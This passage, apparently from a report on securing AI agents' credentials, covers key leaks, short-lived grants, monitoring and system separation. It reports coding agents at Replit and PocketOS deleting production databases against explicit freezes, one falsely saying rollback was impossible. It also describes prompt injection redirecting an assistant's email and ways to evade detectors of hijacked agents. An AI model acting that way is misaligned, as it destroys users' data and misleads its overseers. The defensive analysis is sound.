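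GitGuardian automatically alerts accounts that expose secrets. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported that GitGuardian sent nine such alerts while CISA's files were public, but they went unanswered. The files stayed up for about six months, until a GitGuardian researcher asked a journalist for help. CISA then took more than 48 hours to revoke its Amazon keys and was still replacing other keys over a week after the first notice, according to KrebsOnSecurity. CISA's logs contained no record of the credentials being used outside its own systems.

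The delay was partly due to the amount of work, which Ayrey counts as more than ten replacement procedures involving at least six suppliers. In *Lessons from CISA's Recent Cyber Incident*, the agency's own account, Werntz and Libbey advise other organisations to have well-tested key management. According to GitGuardian, companies often leave a key active because they don't know who owns it or what will break without it. Sharing keys makes this worse, because revoking one key stops every agent that uses it.

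Replacing a leaked key quickly does not change its permissions. If the company revokes the leaked mail key and gives the assistant a new one with the same access, the assistant can still send the summary to Bob. The access can also be far wider than the key's owner thinks. Demir and colleagues found that the 119 working GitHub tokens in their study could reach 9,720 projects, 3,496 of them through a single token. One owner, a developer of firmware for drones and toys, said the exposed token could only read public projects, then checked and found it had full access.

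## The Workload Authorization Grant: issuing credentials when they are needed

Just-in-time issuance, the second layer of control, gives agents short-lived credentials instead of lasting keys. Companies would then have fewer leaked keys to replace.

Ordinary cloud programs already obtain credentials when they need them. *Workload Identity* (Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho, 2026) describes an industry-wide move away from stored secrets, in which a program exchanges its workload identity for a credential that gives access to a particular resource. The Workload Authorization Grant (WAG), an Internet-Draft, applies the same idea to AI agents that use other companies' services. Paul Carleton of Anthropic published the first version in August 2026, and co-authors from OpenAI, Okta, Defakto and Ping Identity had joined by November.

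### Why agents end up sharing a key

Carleton starts from how companies create agents. A team may set one up for each chat channel, code project or data pipeline and keep it for weeks or months. The person who creates the agent usually has no authority to issue credentials for the services it will use. Giving every agent its own key would mean asking an administrator each time, so in practice all the agents in an installation share one key.

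Suppose the reviewing agent in the report task belongs to the whole sales department. It checks the figures in draft reports against the records store, which an outside vendor hosts. Anyone in the department can send it a draft, so it shouldn't use any one employee's login. Without WAG, it would probably share a key with the department's other agents.

### One request, step by step

Before any agent connects, an administrator at the company adds one entry to the vendor's authorisation server. The entry names the agent platform's issuer, the server that signs statements about the company's agents. The vendor's server fetches the issuer's public keys from a published address, so the administrator does not copy any keys. The administrator also decides which permissions each kind of agent gets. For example, agents in the sales group may read sales records.

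In the August version of the draft, a request then works like this:

1. The reviewing agent needs to look up a figure. The platform signs a short statement, the grant, which names the agent, the vendor's authorisation server as the recipient, and an expiry time.
2. The agent presents the grant to that server and names the records store as the resource it wants to use.
3. The server checks the signature against the platform's public keys, and checks that the grant is addressed to it and has not expired.
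4. The server applies the vendor's own policy to decide what this agent may do, if anything.
5. If the policy allows access, the server returns an access token for the records store.

The token looks like any other OAuth token, so the records store itself needs no changes. The grant might contain the following:

```
{
  "iss": "https://company.agents.platform.example",
  "sub": "wimse://company.agents.platform.example/agent/4c81e0d7",
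  "aud": "https://login.records.example",
  "iat": 1796467200,
  "exp": 1796467500,
  "jti": "b52e-0917",
  "name": "Report Reviewer",
  "groups": ["sales"],
  "roles": ["reviewer"]
}
```

The times in "iat" and "exp" are 300 seconds apart, as in Carleton's example, so this grant lasts five minutes. The agent's identifier in "sub" ends in a meaningless string that the platform never reuses for another agent. If the identifier were "sales-reviewer" and the platform gave it to a new agent next year, that agent would get the old one's access. People can change the display name freely, because the vendor must not base any decision on it.

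The group and role are the platform's description of the agent and carry no permissions of their own. One vendor may let a "reviewer" read everything while another gives it no access.

### Why nobody has to register each agent

The vendor's server must not reject an agent just because it has no record of that agent. As long as the grant comes from the trusted issuer, the administrator's single entry also covers agents created later. If the sales department adds another agent tomorrow, that agent can read sales records from its first request.

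To retire an agent, the platform stops signing grants for it, and the agent's access ends when its last grant and last token expire. With a five-minute grant and a ten-minute token, that takes at most fifteen minutes. The vendor gets no notice that the agent has been permanently retired, which Carleton acknowledges as a gap.

*Anthropic tests giving Claude agents their own credentials* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that CVS Health already uses WAG to connect its agents to internal servers. Its teams can build agents without an administrator setting up access for each one. But this also makes a security decision less visible, because whoever can put an agent in the sales group can now give it access to the sales records, and the people who run the records store may never look at the request.

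### A draft that companies already use

The November version is still an individual draft, intended for Informational status. In a note to readers, Carleton and the co-authors call it early and exploratory and say it "does not describe a shipped or committed design". About five weeks later, Anthropic announced support for it in two products. Anthropic calls WAG an open standard, which is true only in the sense that anyone may implement it.

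Support is in public beta for Claude Tag, where administrators choose which Slack channels can reach a service, and in private beta for Claude Managed Agents. Pogorelec reports that Datadog and PostHog accept the grants in their Model Context Protocol servers and that Okta is developing an integration. These companies may have to rework what they have built, since any part of the draft could still change, or the draft could be withdrawn.

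WAG also covers only agents that act on their own behalf. That suits the reviewing agent but not the assistant, which reads records for a particular employee and should see only what that employee may see. If the assistant used WAG, the vendor would apply the assistant's permissions instead of the employee's. An employee who may see only one region's sales could then ask the assistant for every region's, and the records store would allow the request.

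### Cross App Access: acting for an employee

*Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) covers this case. Its method, informally called Cross App Access, relies on the company's identity provider, the login service employees use to sign in to all their applications. The OAuth working group has adopted the draft, which is intended for the standards track, so it is further along than WAG. Parecki and Campbell also co-wrote WAG.

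For the assistant, the exchange would go as follows:

1. The employee signs in to the assistant through the identity provider, which gives the assistant a signed statement of who the employee is.
2. The assistant sends this statement back to the identity provider and asks for a grant addressed to the records vendor's authorisation server.
3. If company policy allows the connection, the identity provider signs a grant that names the employee and the assistant. It can also include a scope, such as "records.read".
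4. The assistant presents the grant to the vendor's server. That server already trusts the identity provider, because employees use it to log in to the records store.
5. The vendor's server finds the employee's account and applies its own policy. It may narrow the requested access or refuse it. Otherwise it returns an access token.

The employee never sees a consent screen for the records store. In ordinary OAuth, employees connect applications to one another themselves, and the identity provider does not see the connections. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Implementing enterprise-managed MCP authorization in Keycloak* attributes two problems to this arrangement. Administrators lose track of which agents can reach which systems, and constant prompts lead to approval fatigue.

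The Model Context Protocol's optional extension for central control, which became stable in June, uses Cross App Access. *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (Carleton, 2026) names Anthropic, Microsoft and Okta among the companies adopting it. Giving up the consent screen seems a small loss when the data are company records, since the company is entitled to decide who reads them.

WAG identifies the individual agent to the vendor but not the employee, while the required fields in Cross App Access identify the employee and the application but not the particular agent running. Okta, which sells Cross App Access, says it records the chain of delegation. But the May version of the draft has only an optional field for an agent acting on the employee's behalf, and leaves the rules for using it to future extensions. Carleton also intends WAG to work with such a field, and in August left the details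 to later documents.

### Proving possession of a key

Ideally, a just-in-time credential would expire quickly, work at only one service, permit only what the task needs, and be usable only by the holder of a particular private key. Both grants expire and name one recipient. But the August version of WAG still used a bearer grant, so anyone who copied it could present it until it expired. Carleton had listed proof of possession as future work.

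OAuth usually does this with Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP). The assistant creates a pair of keys and keeps the private key secret. When it requests a token, it sends the public key and a signature made with the private key, and the authorisation server puts a hash of the public key into the token.

The assistant then signs a fresh proof for every request. The proof contains the request's method (such as GET for reading), the web address, the time, a unique number and a hash of the access token. The records store checks that the proof's key matches the hash in the token and that the other details match the request. It can also reject a proof whose number it has already seen. A thief who copies the token from a log cannot sign a new proof, and a thief who also copies an old proof cannot use it for a different address.

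*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) tested one implementation on eight cases, including a stolen token without its key, a token with the wrong key, a repeated proof, and proofs made for a different method, address or token. The implementation handled all eight correctly. Such a test can catch coding mistakes, but it can't show how often DPoP would stop a real attack.

DPoP also does not cover the content of a request. If the mail service receives all messages at one URL, a message to Alice needs the same kind of proof as a message to Bob.

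Clients need to know when a server expects such proofs. Smith's *OAuth Authorization Server Metadata Parameter for Requiring DPoP*, also an individual draft, proposes a setting that authorisation servers can publish to show that they always require the proofs.

### Six months against five minutes

A shorter life makes a stolen credential much less useful. Suppose a credential lasts for a time L and a thief is equally likely to copy it at any moment t of that life. The thief can then use it for L − t, which on average comes to

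(1/L) ∫₀ᴸ (L − t) dt = L/2

A key that lasts a year therefore stays usable for about six months after the theft, and a ten-minute token for five minutes. The key's period is more than 50,000 times as long. Many real keys have no expiry date.

Some services issue credentials that expire even sooner. In November 2026, Trigger.dev, which runs background jobs for software developers, began issuing identity tokens that expire after five minutes. *Workload identity (OIDC)* (Arderne, 2026) shows a job exchanging one of these tokens for a short-lived Anthropic token. Developers can therefore now avoid at least one of the static keys that the OpenID Foundation complained about in March.

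The average assumes that tokens are stolen at random times. Malicious software that watches the agent can copy each token as it arrives and use it for the full ten minutes. A token found in last week's log has already expired, so short lifetimes help most against the slow leaks that secret scanners look for, such as keys in old files and build logs.

Short-lived credentials help much less against an automated attack. The agent at PocketOS deleted the production database in nine seconds, and a ten-minute token would have given it plenty of time.

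### When the intruder controls the agent

Expiry and DPoP both protect against someone who steals a credential and uses it elsewhere. An intruder who controls the agent doesn't need to steal one, and can have the agent request a new token when the old one expires. The platform signs the grant because the request comes from the genuine agent, and the DPoP check succeeds because the agent signs with its own key.

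An intruder who goes unnoticed for six months has the same access with about 26,000 ten-minute tokens in a row as with a single long-lived key. Once someone notices, the short-lived tokens make it easier to cut off access. The company can tell the platform to stop signing, and within minutes the agent loses access to every service that relies on the grants, without anyone having to find its keys.

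The issuer becomes an obvious target. Someone with the platform's signing key could write a grant for any agent, in any group and with any role. They could also invent an agent, because the vendor's server has to accept identifiers it has never seen. Carleton's August version limits the damage by requiring a separate issuer for each customer, so that a key stolen from one customer's issuer is useless against another customer. This may not help if the attacker breaks into the platform that runs all the issuers.

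The company also depends on the issuer staying online. A thousand agents with ten-minute tokens need about 100 new tokens a minute. If the issuer fails and the agents' renewals are evenly spread, half the agents lose access within five minutes and the rest within ten. Longer-lived tokens give the company more time to repair the issuer, but they also let a thief use a stolen token for longer.

Long tasks need repeated token renewals. An eight-hour job needs 48 ten-minute tokens. The August version of WAG bans refresh tokens, so the agent has to present a valid grant for each new token, and the vendor can apply any change in its policy at that point.

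With Cross App Access, the identity provider may accept a refresh token and issue a new grant without another login, so the assistant can work through the night. The provider can refuse if the employee has since left the company. But if the employee has cancelled only this report, the provider cannot detect this unless the assistant or the employee notifies it.

### Who chooses the scope

In WAG, the vendor still has to decide what each token permits. Its policy can base this on the agent's group and role, which do not change between tasks. The reviewing agent would then get the same access to check a single figure as to review the annual accounts.

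Agents that choose their own scopes tend to request every one they might ever need. Cloudflare now lets developers mark some scopes as optional, so users can decline them on the consent screen, according to InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Optional OAuth Scopes, Letting Developers Mark What Users May Decline* (2026). This gives careful users a choice, but they have to guess which permissions the agent will need.

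Zhou and Zhang's survey describes several systems that try to choose the scope from the task. El Helou and colleagues' system compares the task description with the available scopes by meaning and issues a token with those that match. MiniScope waits until the agent has proposed a plan, then selects permissions that cover it. CAPMAS also matches scopes by meaning but issues them as macaroons, which agents further down the chain can narrow but not widen. If the first match was too broad, those agents receive the unneeded permissions too, unless one earlier in the chain has removed them.

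For the report task, a good matcher would probably choose "records.read" and "mail.send" and leave out "records.write". That is the best choice available, but it still allows the message to Bob.

The survey gives no error rates for these systems, and a single accuracy figure would not separate scopes that are too narrow from scopes that are too broad. Someone notices a scope that is too narrow because the work stops, but when the scope is too broad the work still finishes on time and nobody has a reason to look at the token. Errors also add up over a long task. If a matcher were right 95% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get ten choices in a row right only about 60% of the time.

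Sometimes there is no single correct scope to measure against. Google's catalogue of 517 APIs lists the scopes that authorise each operation. Where it lists several, any one is enough, and the developer chooses. Suppose one scope lets the assistant read every record, and another lets it read and edit only the March folder. Either would let it read a March record, and neither is narrower than the other.

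*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examines how much of such a catalogue fits the hierarchy that the Model Context Protocol's rules assume, where a broader scope includes the narrower ones. It also notes that ToolPrivBench, which tests whether agents choose tools with more privilege than they need, discards cases where the difference in privilege is ambiguous. Scores on the test therefore leave out some of the hardest choices.

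*Compromise Is Not Consequence* avoids the problem by having the researchers specify the permitted actions and resources for each task, which the model under test cannot change. The experiment can therefore show what well-chosen limits achieve, but not whether software could have chosen them.

*Beyond OAuth* (2026) argues that finer scopes would not be enough. For example, no scope can require the recipient to be the address the company directory returned, because that depends on an answer from another service. The paper proposes a replacement, PAUTH, which authorises the specific operations that a task implies. PAUTH uses a language model only once, at registration, to translate text into a restricted grammar, and the remaining steps follow fixed rules. An agent could use PAUTH only with services that support it.

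SUDP, another system in Zhou and Zhang's survey, keeps the service's credential away from the agent. A separate custodian holds the credential. The user approves a standardised description of one operation, and the custodian carries out only an operation that matches it. For the report, the employee would approve sending this summary to Alice, and the custodian would not send it to Bob. Like the signed payments, SUDP suits a single message better than hundreds of reads.

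## The Drift token theft of 2025: detecting unusual use

Monitoring, the third layer of control, is meant to detect stolen or misused credentials from how they are used. In August 2025, attackers used genuine, still-valid tokens to copy data from the customer records of many companies. Several of the victims were security companies, and some learned of the theft only when a supplier told them.

### From GitHub to the customers' records

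The tokens belonged to Drift, an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. Its owner, Salesloft, sells software for sales teams. Customers could connect Drift through OAuth to other services, such as Salesforce, where companies keep customer records and support cases. Drift's systems stored the resulting tokens.

The intrusion began months before the theft. According to a security notice on Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the security firm Mandiant found that someone had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025. The intruder downloaded code and searched it for secrets, later got into the Amazon cloud environment that ran Drift, and took the customers' tokens from there.

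From 8 to 18 August the attackers used these tokens to copy data out of customers' Salesforce accounts. Google's threat researchers conclude that the main aim was to collect more credentials (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*). The attackers searched the copied text for passwords, Amazon keys and access tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Support cases are a good place to look because customers sometimes paste keys into them when something breaks. On 9 August the attackers also used Drift's email tokens to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

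Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected. By the time CyberScoop published *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks*, nearly 40 had publicly disclosed their involvement, including more than 20 security vendors.

Cloudflare (2025), which runs network services for websites, reconstructed the theft of its own data from logs:

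- **12 August:** At 22:14 the attacker logged in with the stolen credential and listed every type of record in the account.
- **13 August:** The attacker studied how support cases were structured and ran a broad query on them.
- **14 August:** Over several hours, the attacker counted accounts and users, and looked up the limits that Salesforce sets on automated requests.
- **16 August:** After almost 48 hours of silence, the attacker returned to count the support cases.
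- **17 August:** At 11:11 the attacker logged in from a new address and exported the text of the cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide it.

Cloudflare later searched the stolen text, found 104 of its own API tokens and replaced them all. It saw no sign that anyone had misused them.

### Who noticed, and when

Salesloft wrote in its first notice that it had detected a security issue in Drift. But Salesforce told the data security company Rubrik that it had detected unusual Drift activity, according to Rubrik's *Salesforce-Connected Third-Party Drift Application Supply Chain Incident Response* (2025). It is unclear from the public accounts which company detected the problem first.

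On 20 August, two days after the last known thefts from Salesforce, the two companies revoked every active access and refresh token for Drift's Salesforce connection. They had to include the refresh tokens because short-lived access tokens give little protection if a thief can keep using a refresh token to get new access tokens.

Customers heard later. Salesforce told Rubrik on 22 August, and Workday and Cloudflare learned of the problem on the 23rd, six days after the attacker exported Cloudflare's cases. CyberScoop reports that Salesforce first alerted Zscaler about a week after the thefts had ended, saying that unauthorised addresses were using Zscaler's Drift token. Zscaler had stopped using Drift in July but had not yet retired the token at the time of the thefts. It planned to do so by the end of August, after checking that nothing still used it. An unused token is the easiest kind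 to monitor because any use of it is suspicious.

Cutting off the remaining access took longer. Google confirmed the theft of the email tokens on 28 August, revoked them and disabled Drift's connection to Google Workspace. Some customers had connected Drift to other services with API keys, which they had to revoke themselves, one service at a time. Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September and brought it back on 16 September.

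### Scoring a departure from normal use

Anomaly detection compares activity with a record of what is normal for a particular identity. For a credential, the record might cover where requests come from and when, how much data they fetch and in what order. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* points out that programs usually connect from a fairly fixed range of addresses, whereas people move around. Drift should have been an easy case, because Salesloft told partners that all its traffic came from a known set of addresses.

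A detector then has to turn departures from the record into a score. One simple method adds up how surprising each feature of a session is:

S = −Σ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the identity's past sessions that had feature i. Suppose one in 1,000 of a chat agent's sessions comes from a new address, one in 500 lists every type of record, and one in 2,000 exports more than 10,000 records. A session with all three features scores about 10 + 9 + 11 = 30 bits, which corresponds to one session in a billion.

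That figure is correct only if the features are independent, and often they are not. If Drift's operator moved it to new servers, the new installation might connect from a new address and fetch everything again in its first session. A detector that treated this as a one-in-a-billion event would greatly underestimate how likely it is.

A company can set several thresholds, so that a moderate score alerts an analyst, a higher one holds the request until someone confirms it, and a very high one revokes the token. The best response also depends on how much time there is to act. At Cloudflare, an alert about the unfamiliar address at the first login would have come four and a half days before the export. An alert about the export's size would have left about three minutes to respond, so only an automatic block could have stopped it.

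The company also needs the right logs. The attackers sent their requests straight to Salesforce, so nothing passed through Cloudflare's own network. Cloudflare advises companies to include logs of traffic between their suppliers in their monitoring, but admits that they can be hard to capture.

Okta avoided the problem with a fixed rule that involved no score or threshold. *The Salesloft incident* (Okta, 2025) reports that Salesforce refused attempts to use Okta's Drift token because the requests came from an address that was not on Okta's approved list. But many services do not offer such lists, and CyberScoop reports that setting them up is slow manual work that needs information from every supplier.

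Okta's security chief, David Bradbury, argues that DPoP would also have prevented the theft. It probably would have stopped thieves who had only the token, but these attackers had been inside Drift's cloud environment and might have found the private keys there too, or sent requests from Drift's own addresses.

### Ten malicious calls in a million

Suppose a company's agents make one million calls a day, of which ten are malicious. Its detector catches 99% of the malicious calls and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the harmless ones. On an average day it produces:

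True alarms: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9

False alarms: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real because the base rate, the share of all calls that are malicious, is so low. Harmless calls outnumber malicious ones by almost 100,000 to one, so even a tiny false-alarm rate produces far more alarms than the attacks do. Perfect detection would add only one true alarm every ten days. For half the alarms to be real, the company would have to cut the false-alarm rate a hundredfold, to about one call in 100,000.

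If an analyst needs five minutes for each alarm, a day's alarms take 84 hours to review, which is more than ten people can do in a working day. Automatic revocation would save that work but would disconnect legitimate agents about 1,000 times a day. Attackers could also cause outages by planting text that makes an agent behave oddly, so that its access is revoked.

Salesforce's response to the Drift theft shows how disruptive a precautionary disconnection can be. Salesforce also disconnected Salesloft's main product, which is separate from Drift. Salesloft's users could no longer exchange records with Salesforce, and they lost access to their deals and forecasts or saw outdated ones. Mandiant eventually found evidence of only limited reconnaissance in that product's systems. The precaution was reasonable, given what Salesforce knew, but a company could hardly disconnect a product for every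 alarm.

Detection is easier if the ten malicious calls come from one thief, because the company then has to catch only one of them. If a stricter threshold caught half the malicious calls and flagged 0.001% of the harmless ones, it would give about five true alarms and ten false ones a day. The chance of missing all ten malicious calls would be 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. This again assumes that the detector catches or misses each call independently, but a thief's calls tend to resemble one another, so a detector that misses one may well miss the rest.

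Automatic responses make most sense where a mistake does little harm. Waiting for an employee to confirm a large export delays it by a few minutes, though frequent requests would bring back approval fatigue. Automatic revocation is best kept for nearly conclusive evidence, such as activity on a token that the company has stopped using.

### Passing a warning to other companies

Salesforce could stop accepting Drift's tokens, but it had no control over the ones that Google accepted. The Shared Signals standards, which AIMS uses for late revocation, provide a common way for one service to warn another in such cases.

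One company acts as the transmitter and another as the receiver. They first agree on which types of event to report (Tulshibagwale, 2025, *SGNL welcomes the publication of the final Shared Signals and CAEP specifications!*). When one occurs, the transmitter sends a "security event token", a signed message that identifies the account or session and what happened to it. Despite its name, this token gives no access. The receiver checks the signature and can then end the session or ask the user to log in again.

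The Shared Signals Framework covers the delivery of events, and two companion specifications define them. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) covers changes to a session, and RISC covers changes to an account's security (OpenID Foundation, 2025). OpenID Foundation members approved all three specifications on 2 September 2025, by 85 votes to 1 with 25 abstentions, according to API Evangelist. The approval came 13 days after the revocation of Drift's Salesforce tokens.

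With such a system, Salesforce could have warned each affected customer on 20 August instead of days later. But a warning contains only what the sender knows. Salesloft still believed that customers without a Salesforce connection were unaffected, so it had no reason to warn Google about the email tokens. False alarms can also spread, because a receiver that automatically revokes access on every warning will also act on mistaken ones.

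Support is growing but incomplete. *Why CAEP matters now* (Tulshibagwale, 2025) lists Google, Apple, IBM and Okta among the adopters. Tulshibagwale is the technology chief of SGNL, which has also adopted the standards. Developers first tested their products together against the final versions in October 2025 (OpenID Foundation, *Top firms test interoperability of final SSF and CAEP*, 2025). Another profile narrows CAEP's options so that different products are more likely to work together. In September 2026 the working group decided to revise this profile and restart its review (OpenID Foundation, *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification*, 2026).

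### An AI tool's access at Vercel

A similar theft in 2026 started at Context.ai, which had offered an AI office suite. Trend Micro traces it to a malware infection there in about February. The attackers obtained OAuth tokens belonging to some of the suite's users, one of whom worked at the hosting company Vercel. That employee had given the suite broad permissions over their Google Workspace account, according to VPNCentral's *Vercel confirms breach after Context.ai compromise exposed some customer secrets*.

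The attackers took over the employee's account and used it to get into some of Vercel's internal systems, where they could read customers' settings that nobody had marked as sensitive. Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool* (2026) reports that the attackers compromised the credentials of a "limited subset of customers". Vercel disclosed the breach on 19 April, about two months after the infection at Context.ai.

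Once the attackers controlled the employee's account, they were also harder to tell from a legitimate user. A chat agent that suddenly exports every support case stands out, but an engineer may have good reasons to open a system for the first time.

### Agents have no fixed routine

An AI agent's work can vary as much as a person's. The assistant in the report task may read ten records on Monday and a thousand on Tuesday, both times at the employee's request. Its behaviour can also change whenever someone gives it a new tool or updates its language model. A narrow profile of normal use would flag much of this legitimate work, while a broad one could miss a theft.

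A hijacked agent is even harder to detect. Someone who steals a token usually has to use it from another place. But when a planted instruction makes the assistant copy Bob into an email, the request comes from the usual IP address with a genuine token and a valid DPoP proof, and the message is no larger than normal. Only the recipient is different, and new recipients are common.

Researchers have therefore tried to profile how agents use their tools. *TraceAegis* (2025) learns the usual order of an agent's tool calls and flags sequences that break that order or contain steps that do not fit together.

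Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, tested how much information a detector needs about an agent's tool calls. The main dataset, RAS-Eval, had 605 harmless sessions and 3,797 in which an attacker had altered a tool's input, output, or both. One detector received only the tool's name, the length of its response and a hash of the request. It ranked a random attacked session above a random harmless one 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The same kind of detector reached about 92% when given the text of requests and responses.

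Even then, the detector caught only 37% of the attacks that changed nothing but the request, as replacing Alice's address with Bob's would. That figure is based on 57 sessions. All the attacked sessions came from one language model, while the harmless ones came from eight, so the detector may partly have learned to recognise that model's style.

In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) examined how detectors perform when attacks are rare. They used AgentDrift, a set of 12,536 synthetic sessions unconnected with Salesloft's Drift, and recorded runs from another benchmark, AgentDojo. They also tested AlignmentCheck, a monitor in which a language model judges whether the agent's latest action serves a goal the user never set.

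The table gives results from both studies. Its last column shows the share of alerts that would be real if 2% of sessions were attacks. For Zavrak's detectors, this share is calculated from the other two columns, as in the million-call example.

| Detector and test data | Attacks caught | Harmless sessions flagged | Alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zavrak, best detector on RAS-Eval | 92.7% | 7.1% | 21% |
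| Zavrak, best detector on ATBench | 61.3% | 21.1% | 6% |
| Abbasi and colleagues, simple statistical model on AgentDrift | 77.1% | 19.2% | 8% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AgentDrift | 87.4% | 31.3% | 5% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AgentDojo | 88.3% | 3.8% | 32% |

An attack rate of 2% is also 2,000 times the rate in the million-call example. At an attack rate of 0.1%, only about one in 250 of the simple model's alerts would be real.

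The simple model performed poorly when its inputs changed. When Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of all the tools it had been trained on, it flagged 66% of harmless sessions. It had also learned that attacked sessions tend to contain short tool responses, but an attacker can change their length. Adding 1,200 characters to the planted text cut the model's detection rate from 77% to 3%, although the researchers did not test whether the longer text would still have fooled the agent. None of the detectors they trained on AgentDrift did better than chance on AgentDojo.

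AlignmentCheck worked on both benchmarks without training on either, though its developers had already evaluated its instructions on AgentDojo. It reads the details of each call, so it might detect Bob's address. At a 2% attack rate, even its best result in the table would produce about two false alerts for every real one. That is accurate enough for deciding which sessions a person should review first, but not for revoking tokens automatically.

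## The Replit database deletion of 2025: separating systems to limit damage

Segmentation, the fourth layer of control, separates systems to limit the damage from theft and from an agent's mistakes. In July 2025, with no attacker involved, a coding agent deleted a company's live records because nothing separated them from the data it was using for development.

### A freeze that existed only as text

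Replit is a service where people build applications by describing them to an AI agent. Jason Lemkin, who runs the software founders' community SaaStr, spent nine days using it to build an app around a database of business contacts. Replit supplied both the agent and the database, according to a Fast Company report quoted in Universidad de Alicante's *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*.

Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the system. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* gives the instruction as "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". In his own account on SaaStr, Lemkin counts eleven warnings in capital letters. The instruction and warnings were only text for the language model to read, and no software enforced them.

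On 18 July Lemkin posted that the agent had deleted the production database, which held the live data. LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) describes a screenshot in which the agent wrote that it had run "npm run db:push" without asking. Developers commonly use a command of that name to make a database's structure match the code, and it can remove tables. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

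SaaStr explains that the app's preview and live versions shared one database, which the agent could change directly while it worked. Lemkin hadn't realised this. With this access, the agent didn't have to find a stray key or get around a barrier. Replit's later announcement, excerpted by PulseAugur, confirms that its apps had until then used a single database for development and live customer data.

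The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried anyway and it worked, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). As The Stack pointed out, Replit's documentation already said that a rollback covers database changes. Neon, which ran the databases for Replit, typically kept up to seven days of history. If Lemkin had believed the agent and waited more than a week, the records might have been lost.

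### The user's account and the company's

Lemkin said the agent ignored orders and then lied about the result. The Register also reports that the agent filled a database with 4,000 fictional people and broke another freeze on 20 July, seconds after Lemkin posted that freezes could not be enforced.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded the same day. In a post that LatestLY reproduces in part, he acknowledged that an agent in development had deleted production data and called this "unacceptable". He said the agent had given the false answer about rollback because it lacked access to the right internal documentation. Masad also stressed that backups existed and offered Lemkin a refund.

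The two accounts agree about the deletion and the lack of separation between systems. Masad's explanation of the false answer is more convincing than a deliberate lie, since language models often produce a plausible answer when they lack the facts. The agent's statement that it "panicked" after seeing empty query results is weak evidence of the cause, because it generated that explanation afterwards, in reply to Lemkin's questions. Lemkin later told Fortune that the lesson was to challenge such claims.

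Replit began testing separate development and production databases that month, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*. Under the setup Replit now documents, the agent cannot modify the production database and can access its data only through a read-only copy. Changes to the structure of the development database still reach production when the user publishes the app, but Replit flags any that could remove data and waits for the user's approval before applying them.

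Replit also added a mode in which the agent can discuss plans without changing anything. SaaStr doubted that this would enforce a freeze. But with separate databases, an agent that breaks a freeze damages development work but not customer records.

### The same weakness in 2026

PocketOS, the car rental software company whose agent found a forgotten token in April 2026, did have a staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes, separate from production. The agent was working in staging, and it later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, according to Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. But the token covered the company's entire account at Railway, its hosting provider.

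Crane, the founder of PocketOS, complained that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes that narrower tokens existed, including some for a single project or environment, but Railway concedes that its setup process didn't make the choice obvious. Of the token types Abdelwahab describes, only OAuth for outside applications is limited to particular operations, so a production token created to manage web domains could apparently still have deleted the production data.

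Crane wrote the day after the deletion, when PocketOS still had only its three-month-old backup. Customers were arriving to collect cars from rental businesses that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct reservations from payment histories and emails. Railway later recovered all the data.

The weakness recurred at PocketOS, though the cause was slightly different. Replit used one database for both development and production, while at PocketOS one credential gave access to both environments. In each case, an agent doing development work could alter live data, with only written instructions against doing so.

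Another case followed in July. Antipov's *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (2026) reported that an agent running Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a production database for the test one, and that backups saved only part of the data. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* lists 188 cases of harm by agents with no attacker involved. Cyera sells data security products, and a list of failures can't show how often agents fail.

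### Five places for a boundary

A company can separate development from production by giving each its own database and credentials. Under Replit's current setup, the command that deleted Lemkin's records would have changed only the development database. If the agent had tried to write to the production database, the attempt would have failed because its connection to that database is read-only.

Separate accounts apply the same idea to whole services. If PocketOS had kept staging and production in different Railway accounts, Railway would have rejected a request to delete the production volume with a staging token. Separate data stores do the same within a company. If payroll has its own database and login, the report assistant's account cannot query the payroll database, even if it can read every sales record.

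Network limits restrict where a program can connect, usually through a list of approved addresses. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) describes a malicious Model Context Protocol (MCP) server that looks like an ordinary connection to Google Maps but secretly sends its requests to a different address. A list containing only Google's address would block that connection. A list without Railway's address would also have blocked the PocketOS deletion. However, an agent that needs Railway must have that address on its list, and the list alone can't allow a change of domain while blocking the deletion of a volume.

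A container gives a program its own view of the computer's file system, with only the folders that someone has chosen to include. Many MCP servers run without one and have all the privileges of the user who started them. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement in coding agents such as Codex, where each task runs in its own cloud sandbox with a copy of the files, restricted network access and limits on computing resources. At PocketOS, the agent could not have opened the token's file from inside a container that left it out. But if the token was in the project folder, the container would probably have included it.

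A credential-holding proxy keeps the key out of the agent's reach. Suppose PocketOS had put one in front of Railway:

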